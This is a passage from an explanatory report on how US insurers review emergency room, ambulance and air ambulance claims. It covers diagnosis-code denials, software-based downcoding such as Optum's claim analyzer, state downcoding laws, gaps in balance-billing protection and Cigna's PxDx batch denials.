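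The outcome could also depend on whether the doctor found a cause for the symptoms. When the doctor can't explain a patient's chest pain, the hospital reports the symptom itself as the diagnosis. According to *Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?*, only 52% of chest-pain visits in 2009 ended with a diagnosis that explained the pain. If an insurer's list of covered diagnoses included chest pain but not reflux, the insurer would cover a patient whose doctor found no cause, but not a patient with the same pain whose doctor correctly diagnosed reflux.

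Anthem's policy would have exempted the same patient's claim from review, but only because the patient came by ambulance. If the patient had driven to the hospital instead, the reflux code could have triggered a review on a Tuesday but not on a Saturday afternoon. These exceptions spared many people a review. Some, such as arrival by ambulance, are reasonable signs that a patient was frightened, but others, such as the day of the week, have no connection with the patient's symptoms.

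Revising the list cannot remove the errors, because every claim with the same code still gets the same decision. Suppose that 100 patients leave the emergency room with a reflux diagnosis and that 70 of them had symptoms that met the prudent layperson standard. A plan wrongly refuses 70 claims if it treats reflux as a non-emergency, and pays 30 claims that it could have refused if it treats reflux as an emergency, so it makes at least 30 mistakes either way. If a share *p* of the patients with a given code met the standard, any rule based on that code alone will be wrong for at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* of them. Even a sophisticated predictive model has this limit if the final diagnosis is its only input.

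Adding the code for the patient's reason for visit would help a plan approve claims like this one, but would be much less useful for refusing claims, because the same back pain code can be used for someone with a familiar ache and someone who suddenly cannot feel their legs.

A plan may legally pay for a visit that did not meet the standard, but it may not refuse one that did. A plan that decided from codes alone would therefore have to approve every code that a patient with qualifying symptoms might receive, including reflux and most other common diagnoses. It would then refuse so few claims that a list of codes would hardly be worth having.

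### The case for discouraging avoidable visits

Insurers and employers have good reasons to want fewer emergency visits. Giannouchos and colleagues report around 140 million visits a year nationally, costing almost $80 billion, and cite estimates that nearly 40% are not medically urgent. Treating a minor problem such as a sore throat in an emergency room is expensive, and emergency rooms are poorly suited to managing long-term illness. Higher costs can also raise workers' contributions.

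However, the 40% estimate is less reliable than it looks, because most of the studies behind such figures also classify visits after the fact, by their final diagnosis. Staff classed only 3.1% of visits with a recorded triage level as nonurgent and another 24.9% as semiurgent. Some of those patients could probably have gone to an urgent care center. But if trained staff who have seen the patient consider so few visits nonurgent, a plan can't reasonably expect patients at home to rule out an emergency in 40% of cases.

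Financial penalties can also deter people who need emergency care. Chou and colleagues cite studies in which copayments of $25 to $35 reduced visits for both minor and severe problems. High-deductible plans reduced visits for minor problems and, among poorer patients, for severe ones as well. A possible denial is a harsher penalty than a copayment because patients cannot know in advance whether they will owe nothing extra or, as in the earlier example, $8,000. When Chou and colleagues wrote in 2018, no one had studied how Anthem's policy affected patients' use of emergency care or their health.

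UMR's alleged practice made even less sense as a deterrent. With the lists hidden even from employers, members could not know which diagnoses could lead to a denial, and they could not have diagnosed themselves anyway. The lists could reduce what the plans paid for past visits, but they could not help patients decide whether to seek emergency care the next time.

The insurers' argument is strongest for symptoms that are seldom serious. In the data from Chou and colleagues, 47.0% of sore-throat visits could have been denied under Anthem's policy, and only 6 of the 419 ended in admission or transfer. A plan could tell its members in advance that urgent care is usually the better choice for a sore throat, and make it cheaper and easier to use. Giannouchos and colleagues consider telephone triage, telemedicine, better access to primary care, and urgent care clinics next to emergency rooms among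 the most promising approaches, though studies of programs to reduce less urgent visits have had mixed results. Most of these measures at least reach patients while they can still choose where to go.

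## What happens when software lowers the level of an emergency bill?

A plan can accept that a visit was an emergency and still downcode the claim, which means paying it at a lower level of service than the hospital or doctor billed. The claim counts as paid, so the patient may never learn that anyone disputed it.

### How hospitals and doctors choose a level

Emergency visits have five billing levels. Optum, which sells claims software to insurers, describes level 1 in its *Emergency Department Claim Analyzer Guide* as a minor problem that needs very little from the hospital. Level 3 is a moderate problem that generally takes an X-ray, laboratory tests or extra nursing time. Level 4 is a severe problem that needs urgent evaluation, and level 5 covers the most serious cases, including immediate threats to life.

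The hospital and the doctor each choose a level for the chest-pain patient, and the two levels can differ. The doctor's level depends mainly on how difficult the medical decisions were. ACEP's *UHC Clinical Claim Reviews* (2019), a letter from the American College of Emergency Physicians to UnitedHealth Group, attributes this difficulty to the number of possible diagnoses and treatments, the amount of information to review, and the risk to the patient. A doctor who has to rule out a heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs has made difficult decisions even if the final diagnosis is acid reflux.

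The level a hospital bills depends on the resources it used, such as rooms, equipment and nursing time. Medicare has never set a standard method for measuring these resources, and it lets each hospital use its own as long as the levels reasonably reflect them. Two hospitals can therefore bill identical visits at different levels and both follow the rules. That gives insurers a reason to want a common standard, but it also means there may be no single correct level to check the software against.

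### How Optum's tool scores a claim

Optum's Emergency Department Claim Analyzer calculates a level from the codes on the hospital's claim. UnitedHealth Group owns both Optum and the insurer UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare's *Emergency Department (ED) Facility Evaluation and Management (E&M) Coding Policy, Facility* (2024) applies the tool to level 4 and 5 hospital claims, in and out of network. Other insurers also cite the tool, including Regence in *Emergency Department Visits*, a payment policy that took effect in January 2026 and notes the lack of a national standard.

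The tool adds up three weights. The first comes from the code for the patient's reason for visit, adjusted for age and sex. If there are several such codes, the tool uses the one with the highest weight.

The second weight reflects the types of diagnostic test on the claim. The four types are laboratory tests, X-rays, larger scans such as CT and MRI, and a group that includes electrocardiograms (ECGs) and breathing treatments. Each type counts once, no matter how many tests of that type the patient had.

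The third weight is for complicating conditions, such as heart failure. The tool checks the main diagnosis, the secondary diagnoses and any code for an external cause of injury, and counts only the complicating condition with the highest weight. It skips any code that it has already used as the reason for the visit.

One of Optum's examples is a 27-year-old woman with chest pain. Her reason for visit has a weight of 1,000. She had five laboratory tests, a chest X-ray and an ECG, which make three types of test and add 300. Her final diagnosis, "other chest pain," adds nothing. The total of 1,300 puts her visit at level 5. Optum's guide works through four other claims in the same way:

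| Reason for visit | Symptom weight | Test weight | Complexity weight | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | 400 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 3 |
| Cough | 400 | 200 | 100 | 700 | 3 |
| Abdominal pain | 600 | 300 | 0 | 900 | 4 |
| Chest pain | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 1,300 | 5 |
| Cough and shortness of breath | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 1,400 | 5 |

Optum redacts the weights in the guide's reference tables and does not give the cutoffs between levels, but the examples reveal some of the weights and narrow the range for two cutoffs. Laboratory tests, X-rays and the ECG group must add 100 each, and the larger scans 200. The cutoff between levels 3 and 4 is above 700 and no higher than 900, and the cutoff between levels 4 and 5 is above 900 and no higher than 1,300.

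A patient with chest pain fares better under this method than under a list of final diagnoses. If the woman in Optum's example had left with a diagnosis of reflux, her score would have been at least as high, because a final diagnosis can add weight but not remove it. But the result depends on how the hospital codes the symptom. If it had recorded her reason for visit as abdominal pain, which has a weight of 600 in Optum's other example, the same tests would have produced a total of 900 and a level 4 payment.

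The score also leaves out much of what a hospital does. In ICD10monitor's *How to Approach ED Claim Denials*, John Hall, a physician and lawyer, objects that the tool counts categories of tests rather than the resources Medicare's principles refer to. Five blood tests add no more to the score than one, and the tool does not count nursing hours separately.

Under its policy, UnitedHealthcare may exempt some claims from these reductions, including those for patients whom the hospital admits or transfers, critical care, children under two, and certain diagnoses that usually take a lot of nursing time. It may also exempt hospitals whose level 4 and 5 billing does not deviate from the tool's results. A hospital can therefore avoid reductions by billing as Optum would, which makes Optum's partly secret formula close to a billing standard.

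When the tool calculates a lower level, UnitedHealthcare may pay at that level or deny the code the hospital billed. The hospital can send a corrected claim if it left out relevant codes, or it can appeal.

### Aetna's reductions from level 5 to level 4

Aetna has used automatic reductions for years. Hall quotes a 2016 notice in which Aetna said it would lower level 5 claims to level 4 if they carried a "designated minor diagnosis code." Aetna did not list the codes but gave constipation, earaches and colds as examples.

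In 2024 Aetna announced a national review of level 4 and 5 emergency claims from doctors and hospitals. According to *Aetna Emergency Department Reductions*, by the lawyers Barnes and Murphy (2024), the review applied to fully insured and self-insured plans, and Aetna gave no detail about its standards. ACEP (2024) complained to California's members of Congress on the day the review began. The next month ACEP (2024) announced that Aetna had dropped the policy in California but had made no commitment about other states.

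In March 2026, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reported that Aetna was automatically lowering some level 5 emergency claims to level 4 without looking at medical records. The article, *Aetna’s New Automatic Algorithm for Paying Doctors Less*, is an opinion piece and does not reproduce an Aetna policy. In its example, a doctor expects $400 and receives $250.

An earlier account describes a less automatic process. In a letter to Aetna about its reviews of level 4 and 5 visits, AAO-HNS (2025), a society of ear, nose and throat surgeons, wrote that a vendor's certified coders check the claim and the claim history of the patient and provider, then make a "non-clinical edit decision." Even in this account, the coders work from claims rather than the medical record.

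Aetna has published a more specific rule for its New Jersey Medicaid plan, effective March 1, 2026. The rule does not apply to PPO plans, but it shows how such a reduction can work. Under Aetna Better Health of New Jersey's *New Policy Updates* (2025), each diagnosis code has a maximum level for the doctor's bill. If the doctor bills above that level, Aetna lowers the claim to the maximum, but it never lowers a level 4 or 5 visit below level 3. If the claim has several diagnoses, Aetna uses the highest maximum. Aetna adjusts hospital bills separately, based on the tests and procedures on the claim.

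The rule for doctors has the same weakness as the lists of non-emergency diagnoses. If the maximum for reflux were level 3, a doctor who spent hours ruling out a heart attack and reported only reflux would receive a level 3 payment. The doctor could appeal with the medical record, but Aetna would already have reduced the payment.

### Is the software correcting overbilling?

ACEP's 2019 letter describes a 54-year-old man who came to the emergency room at 2 a.m. with chest pain. The doctor ordered an ECG, blood tests and a chest scan, which were all normal or negative, and diagnosed gastritis. ACEP told UnitedHealth that the company's insurer kept refusing to pay anything for visits like this, even after receiving the records, and almost always upheld the denials on appeal. ACEP suspected from the pattern of denials that software was setting the level of each bill from the final diagnosis.

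Physicians also object that insurers correct levels only downward. A UnitedHealthcare representative told Hall that the insurer analyzes level 4 claims but never raises them to level 5. Suppose a hospital bills 100 visits at level 4, and 10 of them should have been level 3 and 10 should have been level 5. A plan that corrects only the first 10 will underpay the hospital overall, even if every correction is right. Insurers can reply that providers choose the level and have little reason to choose one that is too low.

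A provider that disagrees with a reduction has to appeal to the insurer that made it. To recover $150 in the newsletter's example, the doctor would have to send records and wait for a decision. Many practices may decide this isn't worth the staff time, so a low appeal rate would be weak evidence that the reductions were correct.

Insurers argue that the bills have become less reliable. Optum's sales document *Emergency Department Claim Analyzer* cites a 98% rise in emergency spending per visit over a few years, with more visits at levels 4 and 5 and fewer at levels 1 and 2. The trade group AHIP says downcoding affects only a "small subset of outlier physicians," according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025).

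Providers' own software is now part of the dispute. A Blue Cross Blue Shield Association analysis linked hospitals' AI coding tools to $942 million in extra costs for its member plans (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Hospitals using the tools classified more inpatient stays as medically complex. Razia Hashmi, an association vice president, acknowledged that some of this might be correct coding but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely. Companies that make the tools blame the billing system rather than AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

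The hospital analysis covers inpatient stays, so it is only indirect evidence about emergency visits. Sicker patients could also explain the rise in high-level emergency bills. ACEP argues that urgent care centers now treat many of the milder cases, leaving emergency rooms with sicker patients, and RAND, a research organization, also notes reports of more severe and complex cases. To tell whether overbilling or sicker patients raised the average level, independent reviewers would have to compare a sample of bills, including bills that the software did not lower, with the medical records.

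### When the patient pays more

Downcoding usually reduces the provider's payment without raising the patient's bill. An in-network doctor has agreed to the plan's prices, so a lower level generally means a lower price for both the plan and the patient. In an out-of-network emergency, the ban on balance billing protects the patient, and the doctor has to seek the difference from the plan through arbitration.

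In an example using the newsletter's figures, a doctor charges $400 for a level 5 visit, which the plan would recognize in full. After downcoding, the plan recognizes $250.

| Patient's situation | Patient owes at level 5 | Patient owes after downcoding |
|---|---|---|
| Protected from balance bills, deductible not met | $400 | $250 |
| Protected from balance bills, deductible met, 20% coinsurance | $80 | $50 |
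| Not protected, deductible met, 40% coinsurance | $160 | $250 |

The third patient owes $100 in coinsurance plus a balance bill of $150. This can happen if the plan treats an out-of-network visit as ordinary care, or if the No Surprises Act does not cover the patient's insurance. A patient with a flat copayment normally owes the same at either level.

Patients who save money from downcoding may not keep the savings. If the doctor wins an appeal, the patient's share rises again, and a second bill for $30 or $150 could arrive months after the first. The patient faces a greater risk if the plan denies the code instead of lowering it.

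### State limits on downcoding

ACEP argues that the prudent layperson standard already forbids plans to set payment by final diagnosis. The federal rule is less clear, because it concerns what counts as an emergency, and a plan that downcodes a visit still covers it as an emergency. Physicians have won on this point in Medicaid. The *Downcoding Action Guide* from AAOS, the orthopedic surgeons' association, reports that in April 2023 a federal judge found that the payment cuts under Virginia's diagnosis list violated federal law. The state stopped the automatic reductions, but providers later lost a suit to recover the underpayments since 2020. The 2023 ruling does not settle what private plans may do.

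States have begun to pass laws on downcoding. Arkansas and Virginia did so in 2025, and Arkansas now requires insurers to notify providers within 30 days of processing a downcoded claim. Indiana and Illinois went further in 2026.

Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), which took effect on July 1, 2026, bars insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim "based on medical necessity" unless an employee or contractor reviews the patient's medical record. Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026) describes the ban without the words about medical necessity, but they could matter a great deal because an insurer could argue that lowering a level 5 visit to level 4 corrects a code and does not question whether the care was necessary.

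Other parts of the Indiana law do not have this limit. Insurers may not downcode a claim based solely on the reported diagnosis code, and they must disclose when they use AI to downcode. Providers get at least 180 days to appeal and can combine similar claims, which makes it more practical to dispute small reductions. The law also addresses the insurers' complaint by forbidding providers to submit claims with automated tools unless a person involved in preparing the claim reviews it.

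The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, or SB 3114, takes effect on January 1, 2028. Software may still select claims for downcoding, but a "natural person" must make or review each decision. That person must consider the information the provider put on the claim, not the medical record. The act does not require a licensed physician to make these decisions, although Health News Illinois' *Pritzker signs downcoding regulation, other health bills* (2026) reported that it does.

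The act gives providers at least 90 days to dispute the reduction, and the protection is stronger once they do. A different person, with experience of providing the service, must then review the medical records. The state insurance department can investigate an insurer's practices, but it cannot issue a binding decision on the right level for a particular claim.

Illinois also bans downcoding based solely on diagnosis codes. A rule like Aetna's for New Jersey doctors would probably violate that ban, but Optum's tool might not, because it also uses the patient's age and sex and the tests on the claim. It is unclear how far the act helps hospitals, because its notice and dispute rules refer to a "health care professional," which it defines as a physician, physician assistant or advanced practice nurse. By contrast, Indiana's definition of a provider includes licensed entities as well as individuals.

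Neither law applies to most workers' plans. The Illinois act expressly excludes self-insured plans under ERISA, and Indiana's covers insurance policies and health maintenance organization contracts. An emergency doctor in either state could therefore treat two patients whose cards name the same insurer and have the new protections for only one of the claims.

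## Why are ambulance claims harder to decide and less protected?

A plan can pay the chest-pain patient's hospital bill but refuse to pay for the ambulance, because it applies a different test to each. For the emergency room, the plan has to consider what a reasonable person would have feared. For the ambulance, it usually also considers whether the patient could have traveled safely some other way, so it may deny the claim if a relative could have driven.

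Ground ambulance claims also have less legal protection, because the federal emergency rules cover examination and treatment at the hospital but not the ride there. The ban on refusing to cover emergency care solely because of a diagnosis code therefore does not clearly apply to the ambulance company's claim. If the plan pays only part of the bill, the company can often charge the patient for the rest.

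### What the plan has to decide

Insurers' published criteria for ambulances are stricter than the prudent layperson standard. UnitedHealthcare's *Ambulance Services* (2026), a medical policy for its commercial and individual plans, uses that standard to define an emergency. But the insurer considers a ground ambulance trip medically necessary only if it also meets three conditions. The patient must have needed immediate transport to the nearest suitable hospital, a delay must have posed a possible danger to the patient's life or a serious danger to their health, and the patient must have needed basic or advanced life support on the way.

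The policy does not specify whether a reviewer should judge the danger from what the crew saw or from what the hospital later found. This could decide the chest-pain patient's claim, because the crew saw a possible heart attack and the hospital found acid reflux.

Other insurers focus on whether the patient could have traveled safely without an ambulance. Anthem's *Ambulance Services* (2025), a guideline that plans can choose to adopt, requires that any other form of transport would have been medically unsafe. For a trip from the scene, the emergency must also have been life-threatening. Anthem does give severe chest pain that might indicate a heart attack as an example of a medical emergency. A 2025 employer plan described by LHD Benefits excludes ambulance trips if the member could have traveled another way without endangering their health.

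Medicare's rules do not bind PPO plans, but private insurers borrow many of them. Under CMS's *Medicare Benefit Policy Manual Chapter 10* (2018), Medicare pays nothing if the patient could have used another vehicle safely, even if no other vehicle was available. A patient therefore does not qualify just because they live alone and cannot drive. But the contractors who process Medicare claims presume that a patient needed an ambulance if the documents show certain conditions, including signs of cardiac distress such as chest pain. The presumption depends on the patient's condition during the trip, so a later diagnosis of reflux would not remove it.

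The plan also has to decide whether the crew chose the nearest suitable hospital. Cigna's *Ambulance Services* has a requirement similar to UnitedHealthcare's and Anthem's. Medicare considers a hospital suitable if it is generally equipped to treat the patient's condition and has the right kind of doctor available. A better hospital farther away does not make the nearer one unsuitable, unless the patient needs something only the farther one offers. But if several hospitals normally serve the area where the trip began, Medicare covers the full distance to any of them that can treat the patient.

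The nearest hospital may also be full. Medicare contractors presume it had a bed unless the claimant proves otherwise. One contractor, Noridian, accepts a hospital's refusal to take new patients or its lack of a needed specialist as a reason to go farther, but not the family's preference for another hospital.

The price of an ambulance trip depends on the level of care. Basic life support needs at least one certified emergency medical technician. Advanced life support, level 1, involves an assessment or treatment by a more highly trained crew member. Level 2 involves at least three separate doses of intravenous medication or one of several major procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube. Compared with Medicare's base rate for a basic-level emergency trip, the rate for an emergency trip is about 19% higher at advanced level 1 and about 72% higher at level 2, before regional adjustments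 and mileage.

If an ambulance was necessary, Medicare pays the higher emergency rate when the reported condition justified sending an advanced crew and that crew assessed the patient, even if the patient needed no advanced treatment. The payment level can therefore depend on what the dispatcher heard, while coverage of the trip depends on the patient's condition at the time of transport.

Finally, plans pay by the mile, but only while the patient is on board. Anthem treats any miles beyond the nearest suitable hospital as medically unnecessary. Medicare also excludes those extra miles but still pays for the rest of an otherwise covered trip.

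### How the trip becomes a claim

Private insurers and Medicare use largely the same ambulance codes. Each trip normally takes two lines on the claim, one for the service and one for the mileage. For example, if a crew provides advanced life support while taking a patient with chest pain 10 miles from home to the hospital, one line would normally cover the advanced life support and the other the 10 miles.

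| What the plan has to decide | On the ambulance claim | In a complete crew report |
|---|---|---|
| Could the patient have traveled safely another way? | An emergency service code and a diagnosis code | Symptoms, vital signs and the patient's condition on the way |
| Was this the nearest suitable hospital? | RH, for residence to hospital, and the pickup ZIP code | Why the crew passed a nearer hospital |
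| What level of care did the crew give? | A0427, for an emergency trip at advanced level 1 | Assessments, heart monitoring and drugs |
| How far did the crew carry the patient? | A0425, with 10.0 miles | Where the patient got in and out |

The two letters are a modifier that gives the trip's origin and destination. SH means the crew took the patient from the scene of an accident or sudden illness to a hospital, and HH means from one hospital to another. UnitedHealthcare's *Ambulance Policy, Professional* (2026) adopts Medicare's modifiers and applies to ambulance companies in and out of network. In *Billing reminders for ambulance providers*, AmeriHealth likewise tells companies to follow Medicare's mileage rules, which call for rounding trips of up to 100 miles to the nearest tenth of a mile.

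CMS's *Medicare Claims Processing Manual Chapter 15* (2025) requires a diagnosis code on electronic ambulance claims because the format requires one, but Medicare contractors do not use it to decide payment. Anthem's guideline also applies to all diagnoses and has no list of approved ones. As written, both tests depend on the patient's condition and the trip.

The best evidence of that condition is usually the crew's report. Medicare determines medical necessity by examining the crew's notes from the trip, according to PDAC, a Medicare contractor. The claim form has a field for a short explanation, and CMS offers a list of conditions as reported by the dispatcher and as observed by the crew. But neither replaces the full report, which the plan usually has to request.

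### Where automated decisions could go wrong

UnitedHealthcare denies any ambulance transport line without a valid two-letter modifier. It also refuses to pay separately for certain trips between facilities during a hospital stay, except on the days of admission and discharge, because the first hospital should pay for them. Medicare's system makes a similar check when the hospital's claim arrives. It searches for ambulance claims it has already paid for trips during that stay, and the contractor takes the money back.

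These are fixed rules, not AI. Neither the insurers' policies nor the accounts of denied flights discussed below show AI being used to decide ambulance claims. The errors in the next paragraphs are inferences from how the codes and rules work, not documented cases.

The simplest error is a typing mistake. If a biller enters HR instead of RH, the claim records the chest-pain patient's trip to the hospital as a trip home. HR is a valid modifier, so the claim would pass UnitedHealthcare's first check, but the insurer does not cover trips from a hospital to a patient's home. A program that checked only the modifier would refuse the claim for a reason unrelated to the patient's health. A wrong date could cause a similar refusal by making a transfer between hospitals appear to fall in the middle of a stay.

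A plan could also repeat the mistake made with lists of diagnosis codes. Insurers can already match ambulance and hospital claims by date. If a program used the reflux diagnosis on the hospital's claim to judge the ambulance ride, it would classify the patient as able to travel by car, even though the crew could not have known the diagnosis.

A crew report may also be missing because nobody requested it or the ambulance company sent it late. The program or reviewer then has no evidence that the patient needed life support. A program could treat the missing evidence as proof that the trip was unnecessary, but the correct response is to obtain the report. Under Medicare's manual, for example, the contractor should seek more documentation if the documents show none of the listed conditions and the hospital did not admit the patient.

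A program can easily calculate how far an ambulance traveled but misjudge whether the distance was necessary. The electronic claim includes the pickup and drop-off ZIP codes, so a program could find a hospital closer to the patient's home. But the claim would not show that the closer hospital had stopped taking patients that night, or that the crew wanted one that could treat a blocked artery immediately. If a heart test later came back clear, the longer trip would look even less necessary.

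Software could also downgrade a valid advanced life support claim to basic life support if it looked only for advanced treatments and missed an advanced assessment. Under Medicare's weights, that would cut the base payment by about 16%. Medicare's mileage rule can cause a larger error. If a claim omits the mileage, contractors automatically enter 0.1 miles, so a company that carried a patient 10 miles would receive 1% of the correct mileage payment until it fixed the claim.

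An ambulance company can correct a code or send its report. A patient making the same case on appeal may have to ask for the report first, and may not know it exists.

### Why patients can still get balance bills for ground ambulances

When Congress passed the No Surprises Act, it put off dealing with ground ambulances and created an advisory committee to study them, according to PBS's *The No Surprises Act left out ground ambulances. Here's what's happening now*. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2025) attributes the difficulty to differences in how local services operate and fund themselves. Rural ambulances, for instance, travel farther and make fewer trips, so they spread their costs over fewer patients.

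The gap affects many patients because nearly 60% of ground ambulance rides in 2022 were out of network, according to FAIR Health data cited in Axios' *Ambulance bills become subject of surprise billing sequel* (2024). *Emergency Ground Ambulance Costs* (2026), a study by Anthem's parent company, Elevance Health, found that emergency ground ambulance charges had also risen 30% more than medical inflation since 2012. Elevance has an interest in lower charges, but it had data from its affiliated plans through 2025.

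The Ground Ambulance and Patient Billing (GAPB) Advisory Committee met between May and November 2023 and set out its proposals in *Prevention of Out-Of-Network Ground Ambulance Emergency Service Balance Billing*. It recommended banning balance bills for emergency trips to a hospital and emergency transfers between hospitals. Patients would pay no more than $100 or 10% of the required payment, whichever was lower, according to Public Interest Network's *Ground Ambulance and Patient Billing Advisory Committee recommendations 2023* (2024). The committee also wanted health plans to improve coverage of emergency care when the crew does not transport the patient, and every bill to explain how to dispute a charge or denial.

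A ban on balance bills also has to specify what the insurer pays. Under the committee's proposal, the insurer would pay the rate set by state law, or the rate set locally if the state had none. If neither existed, it would pay a rate set by Congress that is higher than Medicare's. Axios notes that if local governments set high rates, the $100 cap could keep insurers from passing the cost on to patients. Those costs could still raise premiums.

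The recommendations were not binding, and the Act still did not cover ground ambulances in July 2026, according to Elevance Health. A bill described in EMS1's *Bipartisan bill targets Medicare ambulance reimbursement shortfalls* (2026) would require Medicare to update its ambulance rates regularly. Higher Medicare rates could help ambulance companies but would not stop them from billing PPO members for the balance.

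Many states have passed their own protections. New York was first, in 2015. Its law lets the insurer determine the "usual and customary" charge, and the ambulance company can challenge that amount before a state agency. Washington enacted a ban in 2024 (Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner, *Ground ambulance advisory group*). *Consumers Still Face Surprise Bills for Ground Ambulances* (Harden-Stein and Hoadley, 2026) reports that five more states acted in 2025 to protect people in state-regulated plans. The billing company ASP RCM Solutions, citing a Commonwealth Fund tracker from February 2026, counts 22 states with protections.

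New Hampshire's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars ambulance companies from charging patients more than their in-network share of the cost of covered ground ambulance services, according to the Becker's article *New Hampshire enacts law ending surprise ambulance billing*. Through 2027, insurers must pay participating companies 325% of the Medicare rate unless the two sides agree on another amount. Other companies receive the insurer's usual nonparticipating rate or the Medicare rate, whichever is higher. Starting in 2028, the state will set rates based on costs.

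However, these laws generally do not apply to self-insured plans, which cover most workers with job-based insurance. KFF Health News reported that California's law leaves out nearly 6 million people in federally regulated employer plans. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma (2026) likewise applies one ambulance coverage mandate to fully insured PPO plans, but not to self-insured plans that it only administers, unless the employer opts in.

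### What the chest-pain patient could owe

UnitedHealthcare applies the in-network deductible and coinsurance to a covered emergency ambulance service even if the ambulance company is out of network. This lowers the patient's share of the price the plan recognizes but does not limit how much more the ambulance company can charge.

KUNC ran a report on an ambulance ride that cost nearly $2,400 and that Anthem covered in full. Suppose an out-of-network company charges the chest-pain patient $2,400 ($2,000 for the service and $400 for 10 miles) in a state that does not ban balance bills. The plan has already processed the hospital's claim correctly, so the patient owes the hospital $2,164 and has met the deductible. The ambulance coinsurance is 20%.

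| What the plan does with the $2,400 claim | Plan pays | Patient owes for the ambulance | Patient owes for hospital and ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the full charge | $1,920 | $480 | $2,644 |
| Refuses six miles beyond a nearer hospital | $1,728 | $672 | $2,836 |
| Recognizes only $1,500 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $3,364 |
| Denies the claim | $0 | $2,400 | $4,564 |

In the second row, the patient owes 20% of $2,160, plus another $240 for the six miles. In the third, the patient owes $300 in coinsurance plus a $900 balance bill. That third claim would count as paid in a plan's statistics, even though the patient owes two and a half times as much as in the first row.

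If a state ban applied to the third claim, the patient would owe only the $300. Under the federal committee's proposal, the patient would owe $100. But a limit on balance bills may not help with the fourth claim. New Hampshire's ban, for example, applies only to covered services, and the patient and the plan disagree about whether the plan had to cover the trip.

A full denial costs this patient $1,920 more than full recognition, whatever order the plan processes the claims in. If the plan processed the ambulance claim first, more of the deductible would go toward the ambulance and less toward the hospital, but the total would still be $2,644.

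### How a plan can deny a protected air ambulance claim

Air ambulances cost far more than ground ambulances, but the federal ban on balance billing protects patients when a plan covers an out-of-network flight. A plan can still decide that the flight was not medically necessary and pay nothing.

This happened to the family of Amari Vaca, a three-month-old in Salinas, California. In the fall of 2022, emergency doctors arranged for a small plane to take him to a hospital in San Francisco, 86 miles away. Doctors diagnosed RSV, a respiratory virus, and he spent three weeks in the hospital. The air ambulance company was out of network for his Cigna plan, which he had through his father's employer. It billed $97,599, and Cigna refused to pay any of it, according to KFF Health News' *A mom's $97,000 question* (2024).

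Cigna denied the claim on the grounds that the baby's records did not show that a ground ambulance would "impede timely and appropriate medical care," KFF Health News' *The Health 202* reported. His mother, Sara England, appealed twice, and Cigna rejected both appeals. Cigna told KFF Health News that it had in-network alternatives to the air ambulance company but declined to answer other questions. Having in-network alternatives would not show that the baby could have traveled safely by road.

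Caitlin Donovan of the National Patient Advocate Foundation said the bill did not technically violate the No Surprises Act. She told KFF Health News that medical necessity seemed to be becoming "a catch-all for turning down patients." Parents in England's position have little choice when a doctor tells them that their baby needs to be flown. The plan reviews that decision later, and would have faced no risk if the family had refused.

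Even when a patient is seriously ill, the dispute is about whether the extra time in a ground ambulance would have endangered them. UnitedHealthcare treats ground trips of 30 to 60 minutes or longer as a possible reason to fly, but only if the patient needs immediate transport and a delay might be dangerous. Anthem (2024) uses a difference of at least 30 minutes between ground and air transport, measured from when someone identifies the need for transport until the patient arrives. Measuring the whole trip can matter in a case like Amari's, because ground ambulances had to carry him to and from the airports. A program that compared only the flight time with the drive would exaggerate the time saved, and one that compared only distances could miss traffic or bad weather.

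Anthem also denied a claim for the flight of a Colorado man having his second heart attack in four months, according to Denver7's *Not medically necessary*. His local hospital could not provide the care he needed, so a helicopter took him about 100 miles to his cardiologist, who found a tear beneath one of his stents. The family owed more than $94,000. Anthem's 2024 criteria list heart attacks as a possible reason for a flight if flying gets the patient to treatment sooner. On the reported facts, this denial is harder to defend than Cigna's.

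Independent reviewers sometimes side with the insurer. In 2020, before the No Surprises Act took effect, an air ambulance company charged $489,000 to fly Sean Deines to his long-term doctors. Blue Cross denied the claim because the records did not show an emergency and he was already in a suitable hospital, according to KFF Health News' *The Case of the $489,000 Air Ambulance Ride*. The insurer later sent him $72,000, then asked for it back. Advisory Board (2022) reported that a reviewer in North Carolina's external process upheld the denial.

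Medicare limits the cost of such disagreements by paying part of the claim. If a patient needed an ambulance but could have gone by road, Medicare pays for the flight at the ground ambulance rate. If the patient needed to fly but was flown past a suitable hospital, it pays for the flight only as far as that hospital. But UnitedHealthcare's commercial policy excludes any flight that does not meet its air ambulance criteria, so a PPO member who needed an ambulance but not an aircraft could lose coverage for the whole trip.

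## Does a doctor's approval of a batch of computer-selected denials count as medical review?

Cigna refused to pay for Amari Vaca's flight, giving medical necessity as the reason. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and some plans promise this in their documents. These rules don't necessarily settle how much the doctor has to do, which is the main issue in the dispute over Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Like UMR's alleged procedure, PxDx compares the codes on a claim with a list, but Cigna then sends the mismatches to a doctor, who can approve the denials in batches.

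Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Neither the news reports nor the court papers describe its use on an emergency visit or ambulance trip. But a plan could handle those claims the same way, and the court in the PxDx lawsuit has ruled on what it means to promise members a decision by a doctor.

### How PxDx selects claims

In 2010 Cigna hired Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to help find savings. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, and The Capitol Forum, his team listed the conditions for which Cigna would accept each test or procedure. For example, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes as reasons for a vitamin D test. After a patient has had a test, software called PxDx checks the claim against this list. If the diagnosis code matches, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical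 director, a doctor whom the insurer employs to review claims.

Denying claims in batches made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small ones. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial, which passes through a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Muney said that paying for cheap tests had cost Cigna less than questioning the bills.

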